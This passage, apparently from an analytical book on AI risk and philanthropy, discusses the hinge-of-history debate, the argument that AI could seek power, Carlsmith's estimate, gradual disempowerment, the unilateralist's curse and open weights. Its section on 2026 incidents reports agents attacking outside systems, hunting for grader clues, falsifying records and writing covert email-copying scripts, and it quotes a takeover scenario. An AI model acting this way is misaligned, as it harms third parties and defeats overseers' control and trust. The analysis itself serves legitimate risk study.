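MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't need a prior, is that people have become more influential mainly because they know more, including about morality. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw. He thought slavery natural and had no idea how long humanity might last. MacAskill would much rather this man had left his money to us than spent it on improving the long-run future himself. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, when nobody had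 yet described nuclear winter and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of creating future people. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, so our successors will be more influential than we are and we should leave our money to them.

Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post that early donors also find the best opportunities. For example, smallpox eradication did far more good per dollar than today's crowded global health programmes can, and founding a new field does more than making an established one 1% larger. He also disputed the post's claim that nobody before the 1990s could have known about the risks from AI, since Turing and others had discussed them decades earlier. In the later chapter, MacAskill accepts that people could have known, but maintains that they could have done little about it.

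The trend also can't continue forever if it comes from growing danger. Shlegeris points out that a species facing a substantial risk of extinction every century won't last for millions of centuries. In a long future, the risk must at some point fall almost to zero, and so must the influence of people who could reduce it. Influence must therefore peak in some century, though we can't tell from this argument which one.

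Mogensen doubts that the trend is well defined. MacAskill suggests that people in 1600 might have had real influence by shaping lasting values through religious institutions, which apparently counts as direct spending. But recruiting impartial altruists counts as investment, and it is hard to see why the two are classified differently. If investment instead meant any spending for the sake of the distant future, everything the philanthropist wants to do would be investment, and there would be no choice to make between investing and spending directly.

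Mogensen argues that even if the trend is clear, a rise in what direct spending can achieve doesn't favour saving, because the value of investing might have risen just as fast since 1600, leaving the choice evenly balanced today. MacAskill's partial answer is that money invested now does its good when someone eventually spends it, so if influence is rising and the fund is growing, investing must be better. The two could stay level only if savings were lost to theft, war or trustees with other aims fast enough to cancel both the returns and the rise in influence, which is plausible over four centuries.

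### Whether "very influential" is enough

MacAskill gives two reasons why it matters whether this is the most influential time, and not just a very influential one. First, in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of superintelligence is the decisive moment for all of history, so anyone who can't believe that we live at the most influential time has to reject that account too. Second, if a more influential time is coming, a philanthropist should save her money for it.

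The first reason affects only people who hold that view, not those who expect AI to force several hard-to-reverse decisions, none of which settles everything.

The second depends on whether the money would arrive. Greg Lewis, another commenter on the post, noted that we should compare our time only with those our money can reach, perhaps the next 1,000 years. MacAskill grants this but thinks the restricted claim is still improbable, since the next few centuries may be just as influential as this one. That may be true, but a uniform prior over the ten centuries in that period gives ours a 10% chance before considering any evidence. In the first illustration, reaching 10% took a Bayes factor of 1.1 million.

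A philanthropist needs to know how many times more good a dollar does now than later, and how many dollars will remain to be spent later, rather than this ranking. In the comments on the 2019 post, MacAskill argued that a careful donor could keep the yearly risk of losing the money, or of its passing to people with worse values, below 2%. With a 5% yearly return and a 2% yearly risk, her expected funds grow about 17-fold in a century. Leaving aside that large sums are harder to spend well, spending now is then better only if a dollar does more than 17 times as much good today as it will in 100 years. At a 5% risk, her expected funds shrink by about a fifth, and spending now is better unless a dollar will do at least 1.3 times as much good later. Another commenter doubted that institutions could keep their values so stable, and cited limited data on two groups of individuals whose commitment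 had fallen by 11% and 18% a year.

Neither calculation depends on where this century ranks among 10 million. Spending now would be justified even in the fortieth most influential century in history if the money could not be spent in any of the 39 more influential ones. Saving would be better even in the most influential century if the next one were almost as influential and the money could grow safely in the meantime.

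MacAskill also recommended more near-term work than his argument might suggest. He wrote in the post that even a 0.1% credence in the hinge claim might justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true. In the comments, he recommended that people who share his concern for the long-run future put significant shares of their effort into both near-term work and building up resources for later.

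## The case that AI systems could take control from people

Many people who think the coming decades are pivotal want philanthropists to help keep AI systems under human control, because they fear that very capable systems would seek power and get it. Bales and colleagues call this the problem of power-seeking and break the argument into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they could get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems.

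### Power as a means

The usual explanation for why AI systems might seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals (the things a system ultimately pursues). Suppose a system's final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or rent computers to search for proofs. It would also prove fewer theorems if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. None of this requires malice or a love of power. The same reasoning applies to most goals one can think of, though not to all of them, since a system whose goal is to do nothing would not need money.

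A superintelligence might gain power by making a fortune on the stock market, inventing weapons or deceiving the public on a large scale. Less intelligent systems might do so through sheer numbers, because software is easy to copy and the copies could cooperate. People might also hand over power themselves, for example if an army let AI control its drones.

Some writers support this step with an analogy to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

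If AI systems gained power on a large scale, they might take resources that people rely on, or disempower people to stop them from interfering. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with better plans than theirs.

People might deploy a dangerous AI system for several reasons. Some will dismiss the danger, as some dismiss climate change. Competition between companies and between governments leaves less time for safety work. A system might also behave well during development and dangerously after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

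Companies have every reason to try to build safe AI systems, because a catastrophe would be bad for business, but they may not succeed. Developers don't write out a modern system's goals line by line. They reward it for doing well in training, and it may end up with goals they didn't intend. This can happen even when the reward is well chosen, unlike the one that led the boat to circle for points. In an experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which was sensible, but it went on collecting shields when the researchers moved it to a world without monsters. During training, nobody could have told whether the system was pursuing shields or safety, because either goal would have led to the same behavior.

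Critics have also challenged instrumental convergence itself. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals, just as people can't be sure of controlling the system's own goals. Dmitri Gallow examined several of the proposed subgoals and found some plausibly convergent and others not.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raised a more basic difficulty in 2015, which is that safety depends on the goals systems actually develop, and human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost every possible goal, can be true and still harmless if developers reliably produce systems whose goals are among the exceptions. The argument that AI could take control therefore needs evidence about real systems, which was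 scarce at the time.

The argument also assumes that AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith thinks many will, because planning towards an objective is useful for complicated work, and training might produce such planning even if nobody intended it. Eric Drexler replies that developers could get the benefits of advanced AI from systems that don't have goals in this sense. Another defence of the assumption appeals to coherence. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with her original drink and less money. Defenders argue that only an agent that maximises expected utility is safe from this kind of exploitation, so a sufficiently advanced AI system will maximise it. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have disputed the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility. The argument from usefulness looks stronger than the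 one from coherence, since companies are now building agents that pursue a task for days.

### Intelligent systems with terrible goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It is meant to answer the many people who find it hard to believe that a machine clever enough to take over the world would do so to prove theorems. Bostrom, who named the thesis, used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end.

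Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon focused on that definition in a 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is that orthogonality is true. They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, while orthogonality is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. A machine that plays Go, for example, would have to be able to see that bribing its opponent would help it win, yet unable to consider that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon conclude only that this argument fails to show AI is dangerous, and they don't claim that AI is safe.

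One reply is that skill at finding means might be enough to take control. A system that can out-plan and out-trade everyone else doesn't obviously need to consider whether its goals are worth having. In that case, both premises can use the narrow sense. Müller and Cannon deny that a system with only this narrow skill would threaten humanity, but whether it would depends on what it takes to win power, which logic can't settle.

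Another reply is that the system could reflect on its goals, but that this wouldn't change what it does. It might fully understand that people consider its conduct wrong. Carlsmith borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

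These replies repair the argument, but orthogonality remains a modest thesis. If it is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible. That doesn't mean anyone is likely to build one, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument is correct. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true.

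| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
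| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He put the incentives no higher than 80% because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler suggests.

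He was least sure how to think about the difficulty of building safe systems. He expected it to be very hard to build one that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, which he thought possible but "a fairly specific behavior".

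If unsafe systems are both easier to build and tempting to use, somebody will probably use them, so Carlsmith gave a higher probability, 65%, to their causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. He went no higher because he expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but damage on that scale is still far from the end of human power, and he gave only a 40% chance that one would lead to the other. He put the chance that losing power would be a catastrophe at 95%, which leaves a little room for the possibility that a world run by AI systems would turn out well. Carlsmith allows that people might one day be right to share power with AI, but he wants them to choose it.

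He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Long chains of premises can also make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and each extra premise lowers the product. The total is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

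The result is also very sensitive to the three middle claims. Assigning each a probability of 20% gives a total of 0.4%, while assigning each 80% gives 25%, and neither choice would be obviously unreasonable.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note on the change which claims he had revised. If he had become certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would have risen only to about 8%, so faster progress in AI is very unlikely to explain the whole change.

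### The incidents of 2026

Carlsmith had little evidence for estimating how AI systems would behave, but more is available now. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity exam that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

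METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, but had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They found that the agents already had a way to work out the exam's answers. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scorer. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, though all the cases METR noticed were small tests.

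This is good evidence that AI agents can knowingly exceed their authorised scope. It also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents' task was to pass an exam, and in trying to pass it they acquired allies, access to other people's computers and some control over the evidence.

The incident is much weaker evidence of a stable drive for power. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no link to its own exam task, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the people who took part in the inquiry, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Not every agent joined in, and the LessWrong version of the summary includes the reasoning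 of one that stayed out because it judged the attack malicious. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident far more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argues that after another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw later models into it and gradually gain control of the company. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. A reader commented that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and hid information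 because that helped.

The reader's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the power-seeking argument the danger comes from agents trying very hard at a task. It also leaves out that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR attributes part of the cooperation to a general inclination to help their peers. Still, Cotra's forecast requires agents whose aims outlast their assigned task, and an attack centered on an exam doesn't show that such agents exist.

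The UK government's AI Security Institute had its own incident later the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the actions included sending malicious files to real people. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so they hadn't escaped from anything. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

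The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted, which seems a fair description. The test shows that an agent may attack strangers while pursuing a task, even if nobody told it to. But five of the seven models tested did not do this. The models had also been told to attack something, and the institute ran them in configurations that were not on sale, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

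Several more cases came to light by late November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all of which happened during evaluations in which Anthropic had mistakenly connected models to the internet. One model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power. Another broke into unrelated accounts and then withdrew. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but said it was uncertain.

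*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), from the Russian site andreyex.ru, reports that in October the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents a task designed to be impossible and told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 of them then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential information. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. If the account is right, a few words in a prompt can produce much of what looks like relentless ambition.

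This year's events make it easy to blame rogue AI for failures that have other causes. When Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase suffered outages in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

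### Losing control without a takeover

The arguments above concern systems that do something their users don't want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever broke a rule or schemed for power. This argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence or orthogonality.

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because she has earned money by doing something useful herself. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even dictators need some cooperation from the population, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need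 helped bring about mass education and wider political rights. People also exert influence deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but these work better when the people involved are hard to replace.

Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, so does most people's influence over what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and an army of machines won't refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers has until now tended to die with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without any followers.

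Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Citizens might vote to protect their jobs, but companies enriched by automation could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable and even rich, but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider both outcomes a loss of humanity's potential and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing them. Making each AI system obey its user wouldn't be enough, because users would be under pressure to hand more decisions to AI.

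The doubtful step in this argument is that people would lose control once they were no longer needed. A retired teacher no longer works, yet she receives a pension every month. The law entitles her to it, and she can vote against anyone who tries to take it away. If people owned the AI companies, or taxed them and shared out the proceeds, they might all live like pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people well off for a time. But the teacher's pension also depends on a society full of workers, soldiers and officials whom the government can't do without, and who expect to retire one day. There has never been a society in which nobody was needed, so we can't tell from history whether votes and property rights would survive in one.

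*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and long supply chains, all of which mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt. A slump halfway through might give people time to change course. The milder outcome is harder to rule out on these grounds, because everyone could keep getting richer while it happened and few people might see a reason to object.

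## The case that one actor is enough: the unilateralist's curse and misuse

Some catastrophes might require only one developer to go ahead with something all the others have judged too dangerous, whereas gradual disempowerment would require most companies and governments to cooperate.

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would be good to hunt. Plenty of other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most optimistic about a plan decides for everyone.

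### How the curse works

In their model, N agents are each considering an initiative whose true value to the world is V. None of them knows V. Each forms an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too low as too high. If p is the chance that a single agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of the N agents does so is

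P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that V is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent goes wrong only if her error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. Left to herself, she would usually make the right choice. But if five agents can act, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58,

and if ten can, it is 82%. It keeps climbing towards certainty as more agents gain the ability to act, unless there is a limit to how wrong they can be.

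Nobody in the model is selfish or even biased. The problem arises because the highest estimate determines what happens. The average of a larger group's estimates tends to be closer to the truth, but the highest tends to be further above it. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who wins an oil field is the one who thought it held the most oil, so he has probably paid too much.

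The result also depends on how large the harm is relative to the errors. If V is −3 and the errors stay the same, the chance that any of five agents acts is only 0.7%, because people rarely mistake something that bad for something good. So the curse applies to catastrophes only if people disagree widely about how dangerous something is, and it isn't a reason to expect well-meaning people to do things that are obviously disastrous. If the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the chance is back to 58%.

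The same arithmetic also applies when one agent can block something good. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. If V is +1 and five agents must all approve, each approves with a probability of 84%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may be examples, though others simply reflect national interests. The curse is therefore not a general argument for caution. A treaty to restrain AI that every state had to ratify could fail because one government underestimated its benefits.

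### When people make the same mistakes

The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but in practice they often won't be. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge this in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, and say that allowing for it would make the model far more complex. Simple cases are easy to calculate, though. If all five agents make exactly the same error, they behave like one agent, and the chance of the harmful act falls from 58% to 16%. If half the variance of each agent's error is shared with the others and half is independent, the chance is about 41%.

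AI developers probably make many of the same errors, because they read the same papers, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make the obvious remedy, a majority vote, less reliable, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters are making. When five agents vote, the harmful initiative passes only 3% of the time if their errors are independent, but 11% of the time if half the variance in those errors is shared.

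The unilateralist's curse model may also be too optimistic about AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to undertake an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Someone who decided in 2015 that advanced AI was too dangerous to build does not run an AI company today, so the people who do run one were already more hopeful than average before they made any particular decision about an AI system.

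### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act out of concern for the common good. Under this principle, when each member of a group could act alone, or block the others alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is for the agents to share what they know. They may then come to agree, and if they simply averaged their estimates, they would do very well. But they may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the act in dispute, as it would be for a scientist who had accidentally made HIV airborne and was deciding whether to tell anyone. People also often keep disagreeing after hearing the same evidence.

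An agent who can't talk to the others can still correct her own estimate, as a sensible bidder does by bidding less than he thinks an oil field is worth. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask how good the initiative would look if she knew she was the most enthusiastic person in the group. Suppose initiatives are on average neither good nor bad, with true values that vary about as much as the errors. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should then act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. With four agents and a true value of −1, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful act from 50% to 9%. It also reduces the chance that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead, from almost certain to 94%. Few people could do this calculation in a real case, because it requires estimating how many others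 there are and how large their errors tend to be.

Under the last method, people defer in what they do but keep their own beliefs. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will work. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would help. More realistically, people could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year.

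The table compares some of these rules for five agents with independent errors.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful initiative (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good initiative (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 58% | 99.99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Voting looks very worthwhile here, but the model doesn't specify who should vote. Three companies might be able to release a technology that would affect millions of people, nearly all of whom oppose it, and a vote among the three could easily favor releasing it anyway. Laws don't always help across borders, because even if every company obeys its own government, the most permissive government determines what gets released worldwide.

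### The mavericks who were right

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection to the principle. They admit it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if people had followed it throughout history. Much of what we now call progress began with someone who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The 2013 version adds that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing.

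A LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes this admission further. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm; Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. The essay argues that people already have many reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to their friends and fear of punishment, so a principle of conformity would mostly add another obstacle to progress. Where caution is needed, as with weapons, it argues that people already understand the danger and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

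Some of these examples don't fit the model. Slave owners opposed Tubman because they wanted to keep their slaves, not because they estimated the common good differently. As a commenter on the essay notes, Galileo and the Church also had different values, and many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. If the others don't share your aims, their disagreement is much weaker evidence that you are wrong.

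Semmelweis is a better example, since most doctors presumably did want their patients to live. But a doctor could try handwashing on one ward and drop it if it failed. His case is a good argument for letting people act alone when the results are local and reversible, but it doesn't carry over to an irreversible act that affects everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues also reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. People may also have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that this might still be true, and that people's instinct to conform already has the effect the principle is meant to have. If so, adopting the principle deliberately would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues accept this possibility but think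 it less likely in modern science, which gives prizes for being first.

In 2013 they also suggested that humanity might just have been lucky. If the mavericks were all in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well, then history contains something closer to one lucky bet than to thousands, and it is less implausible that an irrational policy kept paying off for centuries. This reply is hard to test, and it could explain away almost any record of success. The historical record should at least make us reluctant to apply the principle everywhere.

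In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong agrees with the theory but thinks society has already learnt to manage the problem in most areas, an objection that helps identify where the curse does apply. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if other researchers wouldn't, because years of trials designed to catch the dangers will follow. Most new businesses fail, yet it is good that entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, because the market weeds out the bad ideas and everyone benefits from the good ones.

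Armstrong argues that this protection is weakest for small chances of extreme disaster, in badly regulated areas and with new technologies. Disasters that almost never happen leave little data, so people have to rely on their own theories of the danger and reach very different answers, which in the model means their errors are large. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of the time did not.

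### Publishing the weights

The clearest case in AI is publishing a model's weights, which any developer with a capable model can do alone and no one can undo. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that no common standard governs these decisions, so one company can publish weights that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

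A developer can also go ahead alone without publishing anything, like the fifth company in the first chapter's invented case, which sold its system to a government. In principle this is easier to reverse than publication, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though rivals may have responded by then.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't describe AI companies perfectly, because they are also trying to make money. This could make things worse, since a company might publish a dangerous model to win users from a competitor. But it also gives companies that sell access to the most capable models a strong reason to keep the weights private, whatever they think of the danger.

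The most capable models have mostly been closed so far, so restraint by the leading developers can delay when others get similar capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its general capabilities index. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months.

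In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. It found that open models from most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, and more recent ones only 4 to 7. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from the previous November. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no one defending them.

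The gap between open and closed models isn't closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI warned that its results couldn't show whether open models would soon match the large jump that two closed models had made in April. Over the summer, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, which The Decoder reports beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks.

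A few months help only if defenders can act in that time. When a software company publishes the code of a security fix before its users have received the update, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox browser releases, producing a working attack for about $1,000 each time.

### The case for openness

Publishing weights may still be a good idea. The curse does no harm if V is positive, and people who favour open models think it has been so far. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Open models are also cheap, which helps both small security firms and criminals. One run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with the open model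 DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Openness may also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since a company full of AI engineers is much better placed to use such a model than most organisations that attackers target.

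In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues also raised a political worry, that conformity could help groups that are already powerful coordinate even better. They imagined a cartel of mafia bosses that survives because each boss defers to the others instead of walking out. An agreement among a few AI companies to publish nothing would reduce the risk from open weights, but it would also leave those companies in control of the technology, a danger covered in a later chapter.

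Özcan and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, with developers opening a model only when there is credible evidence that they have dealt with the risks. That seems sensible, and it addresses the unilateralist's curse because a shared test takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer. But it would work only if the test applied to every developer. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models for cyber risk doesn't seem to cover open models so far, and their release can't be reversed.

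The argument for restraint also gets weaker with every release. Once a model that can help write attacks is public, publishing a second one of similar ability adds little harm. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changes almost nothing, even as open models keep getting more capable.

### People who mean harm

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants to do good. Malicious misuse also becomes more likely as more people gain access to a technology, but for a different reason. Suppose one person in a million would use a capability to kill on a huge scale. The chance that at least one person with access would do so is about 0.1% if a thousand people have it, and almost 100% if ten million do.

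The same formula applies to misuse, but p now stands for the chance that someone wants to do harm. The remedies are different because a terrorist intends the harm, rather than overestimating the benefits of his action. Asking him to consider why everyone else is holding back, or inviting him to vote, would be pointless. The useful measures are keeping the capability from him, catching him, and preparing defences such as vaccines. The unilateralist's curse and misuse can also occur together, as in the first chapter's example of the published biology model that became a weapon.

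The calculation assumes that anyone with access could succeed. For biological weapons, that assumption is the main point in dispute, because AI models can explain laboratory work but can't do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the explanations help. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

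AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

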